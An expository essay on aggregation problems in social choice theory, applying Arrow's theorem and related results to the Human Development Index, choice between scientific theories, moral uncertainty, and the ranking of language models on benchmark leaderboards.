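### From rankings to grades

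If UNDP knew only how countries ranked on health, schooling and income, it would face Arrow's problem, at least if criteria can be treated as voters. The index avoids the problem by using more information than rankings contain. Numbers can provide this information, but a more modest way is to have people grade the options in words.

Under median grading, an option's collective grade is the middle one when all its grades are put in order. Suppose Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings form a majority cycle, grade the options as follows.

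| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| 2 | terrible | excellent | acceptable |
| 3 | poor | terrible | excellent |
| Median | poor | good | acceptable |

The collective ranking is B, C, A. It can't contain a cycle, because each option has a single median grade and grades come in a fixed order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with an odd number of voters, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions when those conditions are restated in terms of grades instead of rankings. Independence holds because the order of A and B depends only on their own grades. If everyone grades A above B, A's median is higher. No voter can be a dictator, because the others together can outvote any one voter.

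Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a voting method called majority judgment, which uses more of the grades than the median alone. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover voters who call options good or bad instead of ranking them.

Balinski and Laraki require the voters to share a common language of grades. Michael Morreau objects that if they don't, the winner can depend on how strictly a voter grades. If voter 1 is strict and says "poor" where the others would say "good", B's median falls to "poor" and C wins, although voter 1's opinion of the options hasn't changed. If voters may have any thresholds for the grades, we can learn from the grades only how each voter ranks the options. Morreau proved that a theorem closely related to Arrow's then applies.

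This problem is less serious when graders share a standard. Doctors who grade tumours learn from the same examples, and hotel inspectors work from a checklist. Voters in a national election have no such guidance, and supporters of different parties may mean quite different things by "acceptable". Ranking by median grade can also go against the majority, even when voters agree on what the grades mean. For example, one voter might grade A terrible and B poor, a second might grade A good and B excellent, and a third might grade A acceptable and B terrible. Two of the three prefer B, but A ranks higher because its median grade is acceptable and B's is poor.

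### Numbers that nobody can compare

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even if every voter reports exact strengths of preference as numbers instead of grades, as long as we can't compare one voter's numbers with another's.

In Sen's setting, each voter gives every option a number. We can compare the gaps between one voter's numbers, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If different voters' scales can't be compared, the collective ranking must stay the same when we replace any voter's numbers *u* with *a* + *bu*, choosing *a* and a positive *b* separately for each voter. Independence now means that the collective order of A and B depends only on the numbers that voters give to A and B.

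The proof starts with any two profiles of numbers in which each voter orders A and B the same way in both. The numbers may be very different. For example, voter 1 might give A and B the numbers 10 and 0 in the first profile, but 51 and 50 in the second. Multiplying voter 1's first pair of numbers by 0.1 and adding 50 gives the second pair.

This works for every voter. The multiplier *b* is the gap between A and B in the second profile divided by the gap in the first. Since the voter orders A and B the same way in both profiles, the gaps have the same sign and *b* is positive. Adding the right constant then makes the numbers for A and B match those in the second profile. For a voter who is indifferent between A and B in both profiles, adding a constant is enough.

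Rescaling every voter's numbers in this way doesn't change the collective ranking for the first profile. The rescaled profile has the same numbers for A and B as the second profile, so by independence those two profiles give A and B the same collective order. The first and second profiles must therefore also give A and B the same collective order, whatever the original numbers were.

The rule can therefore use only each voter's order of A and B, which is Arrow's original independence condition. Because this holds for every pair, the collective ranking depends only on the voters' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

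The proof relies on a straight line being able to pass through any two points. It would fail with a third option, because rescaling a voter's numbers doesn't change the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. That ratio gives some information about how strongly the voter prefers A to B, but using it to rank them would violate independence because it depends on C. Scoring each voter's best option as 1 and worst as 0 uses this kind of information, and it violates independence for the same reason that country C could reverse the order of A and B.

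A true zero can replace the third option. If all the numbers are positive and only the unit is arbitrary, we can rank options by the product of their numbers. Multiplying one voter's numbers by *b* multiplies every option's product by *b*, so the order doesn't change, and the rule satisfies independence without comparing voters. Tofallis cites a theorem by János Aczél and Fred Roberts that, under certain reasonable assumptions, the geometric mean is the only acceptable way to average experts' scores of this kind. This applies to the Human Development Index only to the extent that 20 years of life, no schooling and an income of $100 are true zeros.

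### Harsanyi's theorem and weighted sums

In 1955 John Harsanyi argued for adding up individual utilities by considering choices between lotteries, whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and society does the same with its own utility function. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If society must also prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

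Two lotteries that give every person the same utility must have the same social utility, so social utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is society's. With any other odds, individual and social utilities are both averages weighted by the same probabilities, so social utility changes in a straight line between any two lists of utilities. A function with this property is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

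The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's preferences, and dividing their weight by ten to compensate leaves society's preferences unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody decides what counts as one unit of utility for each person, which requires the comparison that Sen showed is necessary. The theorem also starts from one set of individual preferences, and the weights could be different for another set.

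A weighted sum can also rule out a balanced option whatever the weights. Suppose two people receive 10 and 0 under one option, 0 and 10 under another, and 4 each under a third. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the options score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select the third, even though some people would consider it the fairest. Multiplying the two people's amounts selects it, by 16 to 0. If the third option gave each person 6 instead, a weighted sum with equal weights would select it too.

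Tofallis describes a Polish law on public tenders that required more transparent weights. Organisers found they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

A supporter of Harsanyi can reply that tossing a coin between the first two options gives each person an expected utility of 5, so choosing 4 for each would go against what both prefer. But after the toss, one person has 10 and the other has nothing, and it is not obvious that agreeing to the gamble makes that outcome fair. The dispute matters less for the Human Development Index, because UNDP is ranking countries by what they have achieved, and no country is choosing between gambles on health and income. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives little reason to return to an arithmetic mean.

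### The price of a year of life

Any formula that combines health and income implies a rate of exchange between them. The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out the index's rates soon after UNDP changed its method in 2010. Under the new method, an extra year of life expectancy was worth 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still raise its index with a little economic growth. The implied values of schooling, by contrast, seemed far too high given what schooling adds to earnings.

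With today's limits, the formula for the rate is

income × ln(income/100) / (life expectancy − 20).

The formula comes from comparing percentage changes, since equal percentage changes in two scores have the same effect on their geometric mean. One more year of life expectancy raises the health score by a fraction 1/(life expectancy − 20), and one more dollar of income raises the income score by a fraction 1/(income × ln(income/100)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the number of dollars that raises the index as much as one more year of life. The table applies the formula to UNDP's figures for 2023, except India's, which are for 2025.

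| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of one more year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $339 | 8.9% |
| India | $10,332 | 72.5 | $913 | 8.8% |
| Costa Rica | $23,417 | 80.8 | $2,101 | 9.0% |
| Kuwait | $56,612 | 80.4 | $5,941 | 10.5% |

A year of life is still worth over 17 times as many dollars in Kuwait as in Benin, but in all four countries it is worth around a tenth of income. Most of the difference in dollars comes from the logarithm rather than from multiplying the scores. With an arithmetic mean and the same limits, a year of life would be worth 10.2% of income in every country below the upper income limit.

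Zimbabwe's 51 cents had a different cause. The country's income per person in the 2010 report was $176, just above the lower limit of $163 then in use. Its income score was therefore almost zero, and a few extra dollars raised it by a large percentage. With a lower limit of $100, the same formula would have given about $3.70, seven times as much but still only 2% of income. The extreme result depended heavily on the lower limit, the only kind of limit that the geometric mean is sensitive to.

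Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new index by arguing that it measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) and that its exchange rates are not estimates of what a life is worth. If an extra dollar does much more for people in a poor country, fewer dollars are needed there to match a given improvement in health.

This is a good reason for dollar values to rise with income, but it doesn't justify any particular rate, and it can't explain why moving the lower limit from $163 to $100 should make life in Zimbabwe seven times as valuable. It also doesn't fully answer Ravallion's worry about governments, because a minister who wants a higher rank has the same incentive whether the index measures welfare or capabilities. Ravallion asked UNDP to make the trade-offs more explicit. That seems worth doing whichever side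 is right, since few readers of the ranking could work them out.

### What national averages hide

The index combines national averages, so it is the same whether everyone has ten years of schooling or half the people have twenty and half have none. UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which reduces the scores for health, education and income according to how unequally each is distributed among people.

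The measure of inequality is 1 − *g*/*μ*, where *g* is the geometric mean across people and *μ* is the ordinary average. If two people earn $4,000 and $16,000, the average is $10,000 and the geometric mean is $8,000, so inequality is 20%. UNDP would reduce the income score by 20%. If both earned $10,000, there would be no reduction.

For India, Rediff reports inequality of 15.1% in life expectancy, 36.9% in education and 36.1% in income. The adjusted index is 0.700 × (0.849 × 0.631 × 0.639)^(1/3), which is 0.490, a loss of 30%. The average loss worldwide is 21.5%. Gazeta News' *ONU* (2026) reports a loss of 19.5% for Brazil and an adjusted index of 0.642.

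The choice of zero matters here too. A geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, so a single adult without schooling would make inequality in education 100%. UNDP avoids this by adding one year to everybody's schooling before the calculation. If one person has no schooling and another has eight years, the adjusted values are 1 and 9. Their geometric mean is 3, which is 40% below their average of 5, so inequality is 40%. Adding two years instead would give about 25%.

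The adjustment also treats each dimension separately, so it does not measure whether the same people have less in more than one. Two countries could each have half their people with 12 years of schooling and half with 4, and half earning $16,000 and half earning $4,000. In one country the people with more schooling also earn more, while in the other they earn less. If health is the same, the two countries have identical inequality in each dimension and identical adjusted indices.

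UNDP calls this the main disadvantage of the adjusted index. Correcting it would require a single survey that covers the health, schooling and income of the same individuals, and many countries have no such survey.

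## Choosing between scientific theories: criteria in place of voters

UNDP publishes a formula that sets how much schooling counts against income, but scientists have no such formula for choosing between a simpler theory and one that explains more. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency (both internal and with other accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (a tendency to lead to new discoveries). In a 1977 essay, he argued that two scientists can accept all five, look at the same evidence and still rationally choose different theories.

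One of Kuhn's examples was the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. Around 1600 the two were about equally accurate. Ptolemy's theory agreed with the accepted physics, which had no place for a moving Earth. Copernicus's theory needed less mathematical apparatus to explain the broad features of the planets' motion. Astronomers therefore had a reason to stay with Ptolemy if they cared most about consistency, and to switch if they cared most about simplicity.

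Simplicity was also ambiguous, because calculating a planet's position took about as much work under either theory. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, suggests splitting an ambiguous criterion into several precise ones, which leaves only the question of how to weigh them. But a rule that counts all criteria equally would then count simplicity more than once. Philosophers also disagree about the original list. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, notes that others have included elegance, explanatory power and applicability to human needs.

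Weights matter only when the criteria conflict. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* illustrates this with Newton's physics, which it describes as better than Cartesian physics on any criterion one can think of. Kuhn thought that when the criteria conflict, many ways of combining them are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose among them.

### Five criteria as five voters

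Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules for choosing between theories, but Okasha argues that there may be none. Each criterion ranks the theories, as a voter ranks candidates, and the scientist needs a rule that combines these rankings into one. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for such a rule, then no acceptable rule exists for three or more theories. Kuhn could add requirements to narrow down his many rules, or accept that rational people may use different ones, but neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

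Unanimity is the easiest condition to defend. If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it should rank higher. Okasha defends unrestricted domain by arguing that a rule should be able to handle whatever rankings the criteria produce. He allows an exception where two criteria are linked, for example if simpler theories were always less accurate, but doubts that such trade-offs always exist.

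Independence requires that the order of Copernicus's and Ptolemy's theories depend only on how those two compare on each criterion. Stegenga finds this reasonable, since their order shouldn't depend on how either compares with the older astronomy of Eudoxus. But the condition is severe when rankings are the only input. The rule must then treat a theory that is far simpler than its rival but slightly less accurate the same as one that is slightly simpler but far less accurate.

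Non-dictatorship is more open to challenge. A strict empiricist could let accuracy decide every comparison and use the other criteria only to break ties, which would satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. Okasha replies that this doesn't settle which tie-breaker comes first. A more serious problem is measurement error. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every data point, including those that error has displaced, and will then predict new points badly. So even someone who cares only about accurate predictions has a reason to accept a slightly worse fit to get a simpler curve. The philosopher Marcel Weber proposed fruitfulness as the dictator instead. Stegenga answers that fruitfulness can have more weight than the other criteria without always prevailing, and non-dictatorship rules out only a criterion that always prevails.

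Okasha considers two ways to avoid Arrow's theorem and thinks neither helps much. The first is to compare only two theories, as in many of Kuhn's examples, such as oxygen and phlogiston. A majority of criteria can then decide without violating any of Arrow's conditions. But even a correlation between *x* and *y* has three candidate explanations: *x* causes *y*, *y* causes *x*, or something else causes both. The second is to ask only for the best theory instead of a full ranking, but similar impossibility results return if the choices from different sets of theories must meet reasonable consistency conditions.

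### Criteria that cannot change their minds

Unrestricted domain requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings. In 1985 the philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying this requirement to moral values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she argued that a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way and cannot "change its mind". The same objection can be made about criteria for scientific theories. If simplicity means having fewer adjustable parameters, a statistical model with two is simpler than one with three, and no evidence could have changed that. A voter who prefers Labour to the Conservatives, by contrast, might have moved to the right in middle age and preferred the Conservatives.

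Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, applies the objection to science and shows how many profiles it removes. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so with two criteria an unrestricted domain contains more than 2.2 billion profiles. In Morreau's small model of science, the simplicity ranking of seven theories never changes, and the fit ranking depends on which of 511 possible bodies of data the scientists obtain, so there are at most 511 profiles.

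Even ranking theories by how well they fit the data can't produce every possible order. A straight line is a parabola with the coefficient of its squared term set to zero, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely accepts the objection. He considers resisting it by treating a theory as a developing tradition of ideas, as David Hull did with Darwinism. A theory could then have been simpler than it turned out to be and still have been the same theory. But Okasha is inclined to agree that some criteria are fixed. He argues instead that results like Arrow's also hold for many restricted sets of profiles, so the failure of unrestricted domain doesn't show that an acceptable rule exists. He asks what happens if simplicity can rank the theories in only one way and accuracy can rank them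 in any way, but does not know the answer.

Nguyen (2019) points out in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that a theorem from 2006 had already shown that some rules do meet Arrow's remaining conditions. Suppose that X is the simplest of three theories, Y is next and Z is the least simple. One such rule always puts X first and orders Y and Z by accuracy. If both criteria favour one theory over another, so does the rule. The order of each pair depends only on how the criteria rank those two theories, and neither criterion always prevails.

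It is still a bad rule. X stays first even if Y and Z fit the data far better, and simplicity affects the order of Y and Z only if they are equally accurate and the rule uses simplicity to break ties. Nguyen proves that every rule of this kind has a similar defect. For any three theories, either the fixed criterion settles the order of at least one pair on its own, or another criterion settles the order of all three. Morreau is therefore right that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when simplicity is fixed, but the rules this allows don't balance simplicity against accuracy the way scientists would want.

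### Conflict within a single profile

Even when each criterion ranks the options in a fixed order, combining the criteria can produce a cycle. Experiments had found that people asked about options two at a time often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May suggested that these people might be choosing whichever option was better on more criteria. A person who does this in effect takes a majority vote among the criteria, so Condorcet's cycle can arise in one person's preferences.

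*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) gives an engineering example with four designs of increasing power. Three of them, here called A, B and C, rank as follows.

| Criterion | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Low weight | A B C |
| Power relative to weight | B C A |
| Low cost | C A B |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, so an engineer who follows the majority of criteria ends up with a cycle, although the weight, power and cost of each design are fixed. The profile is single-peaked only if the designs can be arranged along one line that works for all the criteria, and here they can't. Some engineers had argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't threaten their work because each criterion favours more of something, less of it, or an amount close to a target, but this only gives each criterion a single peak on its own line.

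This cycle is a problem for majority rule in particular. One can rule out other procedures while keeping the profile fixed by varying the options and adding a condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if A compares with B on every criterion just as C compares with D, then the overall order of A and B must match that of C and D. Neutrality is stronger than independence because it also applies across different pairs. The rule that always put X first violates neutrality, since simplicity decides between X and Y while accuracy decides between Y and Z.

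A short argument with two criteria, fit and simplicity, shows why neutrality causes trouble. Suppose one theory fits better and another is simpler. Neutrality requires the same verdict for every such pair: the better-fitting theory always wins, the simpler theory always wins, or the two always tie. Now suppose the available theories include these two trios, where X, Y and Z can stand for different theories in each row.

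| Trio | Ranking by fit | Ranking by simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| First | X Y Z | Z X Y |
| Second | X Z Y | Z, then X and Y tied |

In the first trio, fit and simplicity conflict over X and Z, and over Y and Z. If conflicts always produced ties, X and Y would both tie with Z and therefore with each other. But X is better than Y on both criteria, so by unanimity it must rank higher. Ties are therefore impossible, and one criterion must decide every conflict.

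Suppose fit wins the conflicts. In the second trio, X then ranks above Z because it fits better, and Z ranks above Y because it is better on both criteria. By transitivity, X ranks above Y, although the two are equally simple. The better-fitting theory therefore ranks higher whether it is less simple or equally simple, which makes fit a dictator. If simplicity wins the conflicts instead, it is the dictator, by the same argument with the criteria swapped.

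A single profile could contain all the trios this argument needs, if it included enough theories. Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved such single-profile theorems in 1976. Morreau's version allows several profiles, because a theory's fit changes with the data, but it never requires a theory's simplicity to change.

To show that such variety is possible, Morreau represents possible worlds as points in space. Each theory picks out one world, and a body of data picks out one or more. The closer a theory's world is to the nearest world picked out by the data, the better the theory fits. The worlds of three theories are the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the data pick out one point on an edge, closer to one end than the other, the theory at the nearer end fits best, the one at the other end is second and the remaining theory is last. Other bodies of data produce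 ties, and thirteen bodies of data are enough to give all thirteen possible rankings of the three theories by fit.

The three theories in one triangle have only one ranking by simplicity, so Morreau uses four triangles. In the first, all three theories are equally simple. In the second, two tie for simplest, and in the third, one is simplest and the others tie. The fourth has no ties. The twelve theories and 52 bodies of data cover every combination of a fit ranking and a simplicity ranking for three theories. Any neutral rule for them that satisfies unanimity makes one criterion a dictator.

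It is unknown whether any real science has theories this varied. Neutrality is also open to question. Morreau sees no reason for simplicity to count as much in ecology as in physics, but thinks that within one field, similar comparisons should probably get similar treatment. That seems right, so fixed criteria alone are not enough to make a principled rule possible.

### Measuring fit and simplicity

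All of these results assume that the rule receives only rankings. Okasha prefers to avoid them by giving the rule more information. As with voters, exact numbers help only if the scales are comparable or at least have true zeros.

His first example is Bayesian inference, which uses two criteria. A theory's prior probability is how probable it seems before the evidence comes in, and its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Bayesians rank theories by the product of the two.

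| Theory | Prior probability | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The second theory ranks higher. If its likelihood were 0.3, its product would be 0.09 and the first theory would rank higher, even though each criterion would still rank the two in the same order. The Bayesian rule satisfies unanimity and non-dictatorship, and it satisfies independence in the sense that the order of two theories depends only on their own numbers. Probabilities can't exceed one, which restricts the domain, but Okasha proves that this restriction isn't what avoids the impossibility, because a rule that used only the order of the numbers would still fail under the same limits.

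Morreau's objection has little force here, because neither criterion is fixed. Scientists can begin with different prior probabilities, and different evidence would have given the theories different likelihoods.

The second example is statistical model selection. The Akaike criterion scores a model by taking the natural logarithm of its likelihood when its parameters best fit the data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three, so the parabola scores higher only if it raises the logarithm by more than one, which means making the observed data more than 2.7 times as probable.

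Suppose the logarithms are −10 for the line and −8.5 for the parabola. Their Akaike scores are −12 and −11.5, so the parabola wins. If the parabola's logarithm were −9.4, its score would be −12.4 and the line would win, even though the parabola would still fit better and the line would still be simpler.

The Akaike criterion subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. Statisticians also use the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100 observations this is about 2.3, so the scores in the first case become −14.6 for the line and −15.4 for the parabola, and the line wins. Supporters of each criterion argue for its penalty from different aims and assumptions. Okasha accepts that avoiding Arrow's problem may lead back to Kuhn's, in which there are many acceptable rules and no agreed way to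 choose one.

Stegenga doubts that scientists often have the information this approach requires. Counting parameters works for models of data, but the two theories biologists were debating in the 1940s, that genes consist of protein and that they consist of DNA, had no parameters to count. Fruitfulness seems to allow only a ranking of theories. Even the measure of fit depends on a convention, since one could add up the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares.

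He also asks what role Kuhn's criteria play in the Bayesian example. If simplicity and scope help determine a theory's prior probability, scientists need a way to combine them, and Arrow's problem could arise there. If prior probability is meant to replace them, the example no longer shows how to weigh the criteria that raised the problem.

In his reply, Okasha agrees that richer information is available only in some cases, and says he offered the Bayesian example as an illustration, not as a translation of Kuhn. He rejects Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale to be compared. If each criterion has a true zero, one theory can meaningfully be called 10% worse on scope and 15% better on accuracy than another, and this is enough to avoid the impossibility result.

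Okasha is right about what the theorem requires, but Stegenga's question about prior probabilities still matters. A scientist can avoid Arrow's conclusion by using judgement to assign those probabilities instead of calculating them from rankings. That judgement then involves trading off simplicity against scope, and Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably disagree about such trade-offs.

Among other critics, Rizza (2014) argues in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* that the missing information doesn't have to come from richer inputs. According to Gaertner, Rizza's solution is to use the positions already in the rankings, as the Borda score does. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, instead defends a more modest view of what rationality requires, which he thinks fits Kuhn's own position.

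### Grading theories in words

Scientists who can't measure a theory's simplicity may still be able to rate it "good" or "fair" on that criterion. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose giving each verdict a number and scoring theories with those numbers. Their method always produces a ranking and satisfies Arrow's conditions once these are restated for numerical scores.

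Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, avoids assigning numbers by using majority judgment, the voting method based on median grades. He suggests how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two theories:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | good | good |
| Consistency | good | bad |
| Simplicity | fair | very good |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories both have a median grade of "good". The version of majority judgment that Boyer-Kassem describes breaks the tie in favour of the theory whose grades on either side of the median are closer together, so Ptolemy wins. If simplicity counts double, Ptolemy has two grades of "good" and two of "fair", while Copernicus has two of "very good", one "good" and one "bad", so Copernicus wins. The method always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the weights, as Kuhn expected.

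Boyer-Kassem defends unrestricted domain on practical grounds. A theory's simplicity may be fixed, but scientists want one rule that works for many different theories and criteria. He adds that his approach depends less on this condition than Okasha's argument does. Without unrestricted domain, majority judgment would still work, and only the proof that no other rule meets his requirements would fail.

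The method depends more heavily on the shared grades. It treats "good" on simplicity as equal to "good" on consistency, which is a comparison between criteria even if nobody expresses it as a number. As with voters, stricter grading on one criterion can change the result.

A group of scientists must also decide whether to combine their judgments across criteria first or across people first. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade a theory on three criteria.

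| Criterion | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | good | good | fair | good |
| Second | good | fair | fair | fair |
| Third | fair | good | fair | fair |
| Median | good | good | fair | |

The median of the scientists' overall grades, in the bottom row, is "good", while the median of the group's grades for the three criteria, in the last column, is "fair". A second theory has the same grades with the rows and columns exchanged, so it gets "fair" by the first method and "good" by the second, and the two methods rank the theories in opposite orders. Boyer-Kassem prefers to let each scientist reach an overall grade first, because scientists may mean different things by the same criterion. However, the group then has no shared assessment of each criterion to explain its choice.

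### Moral theories as voters

A person can also be unsure which moral theory is correct. If the theories measure how much better one action is than another on a common scale, the person can weight these amounts by each theory's probability and add them up. But some theories may only rank actions. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating such theories as voters, with votes weighted by the person's degree of confidence in each theory.

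His version of the Borda score takes the number of options a theory ranks below an action and subtracts the number it ranks above it. It then multiplies this difference by the credence in that theory and sums across theories. Suppose someone has 70% credence in a theory that ranks three ways of spending a bequest A B C, and 30% in one that ranks them B C A. A scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so A wins.

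Credences supply the weights that Kuhn's criteria lack. MacAskill preferred the Borda score to methods that always select a Condorcet winner because, under those methods, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. This resembles the no-show paradox in Alaska, where extra voters helped to elect their own last choice.

Christian Tarsney raised two objections in 2019. The first, the usual objection to the Borda score, is that it treats every step in a ranking as the same size, even though MacAskill had assumed that these theories have no such numerical structure.

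Tarsney's second objection is that the result can depend on how people list the options. Suppose C is a donation to a museum, which could be made by cheque or by bank transfer, and both moral theories rank the two equally. If these count as separate options, A's score becomes 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 and B's becomes 0.7 × (2 − 1) + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so B wins. Splitting C has changed the choice between A and B, even though the payment method makes no moral difference under either theory.

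MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, so that the cheque and the transfer together count as much as the original donation. A would then win again. But someone has to decide how large each option is, and Tarsney doubts that any natural way of doing so would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. The example shows why independence can be attractive even if moral theories never change their rankings, because the list of available actions does change and people can divide it up in many ways.

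### When Arrow's theorem applies to criteria

Arrow's theorem, or a closely related theorem, limits a procedure for combining criteria only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Are there at least three options, and must the procedure always rank them without cycles?
2. Does it receive only rankings, or else grades or numbers that can't be compared from one criterion to another, even by percentage changes from a true zero?
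3. Must the order of two options depend only on how each criterion compares those two?
4. Must an option that is better on every criterion rank higher, and is it unacceptable for one criterion always to prevail?
5. Can the criteria rank the same options in enough different ways? If not, are the options themselves varied enough, and must the procedure treat similar pairs alike?

If any answer is "no", the theorem doesn't rule out an acceptable procedure. There may be several, and they may disagree, as the Akaike and Bayesian criteria did about the line and the parabola.

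## Language-model leaderboards: many tests, one ranking

Leaderboards for language models also weigh criteria against one another, but they use a formula and publish the result as a ranked list. Each model is tested on many benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In the terms of social choice theory, the models are the options, and the voters are the benchmarks or several measurements made on the same benchmark.

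### Averages, win rates and fitted scales

Many leaderboards rank models by their mean score across tests. Others use the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all rivals and tests. These methods can produce different rankings even with only two models.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 33% |
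| Y | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 | 67% |

The mean score gives a point the same weight on every test, so X's 30-point lead on the first test outweighs two five-point defeats. The win rate ignores the size of each lead. It adds up the same pairwise comparisons as the Borda score, so the two always give the same ranking.

Neither method works well when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones would look too good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting a single scale to all the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

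1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared error between the predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

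The weights in this index come from the fit, whereas UNDP chooses those in the Human Development Index. An unexpectedly good result raises a model's estimated capability in proportion to *α* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *α* is the benchmark's slope and *p* is the model's predicted score. With equal slopes, a benchmark on which the model should score 50% counts about five times as much as one on which it should score 95%. If a benchmark's scores bear little relation to the common scale, the best fit gives it a slope near zero, and it hardly affects any model's estimated capability. The index thus tends to give the least influence to the benchmarks that disagree most with the others.

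Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's capabilities, and say they assumed it could for simplicity. The errors in the predictions show some of what the number omits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, and several Claude models did worse.

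### A cycle and a reversal in one benchmark

A leaderboard can also combine different measurements of the same test. HELM, a suite for evaluating language models, includes results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject it records how accurate a model's answers are, how long the model takes and how long the answers are. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat these measurements as voters. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

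| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The three measurements rank the models as Condorcet's three voters ranked A, B and C, so pairwise majority gives a cycle.

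Few users would find this cycle troubling. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 partly because its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter on average, and pairwise majority gives that difference the same weight as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They tried every set of three measurements from a list of six, and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle among any three models. Each subject allowed up to about 30,000 combinations, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but gives little indication of how often a given comparison would produce one. Their tests with accuracy, time and length on 83 selections of models are a better guide to that frequency. Pairwise majority failed to produce a ranking in 906 of 4,731 cases (19%), though in 140 of those one model still beat all the others.

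Ranking models by their average rank, which is equivalent to using the Borda score, avoids cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. On high-school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete data by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Qwen1.5 moved up to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth.

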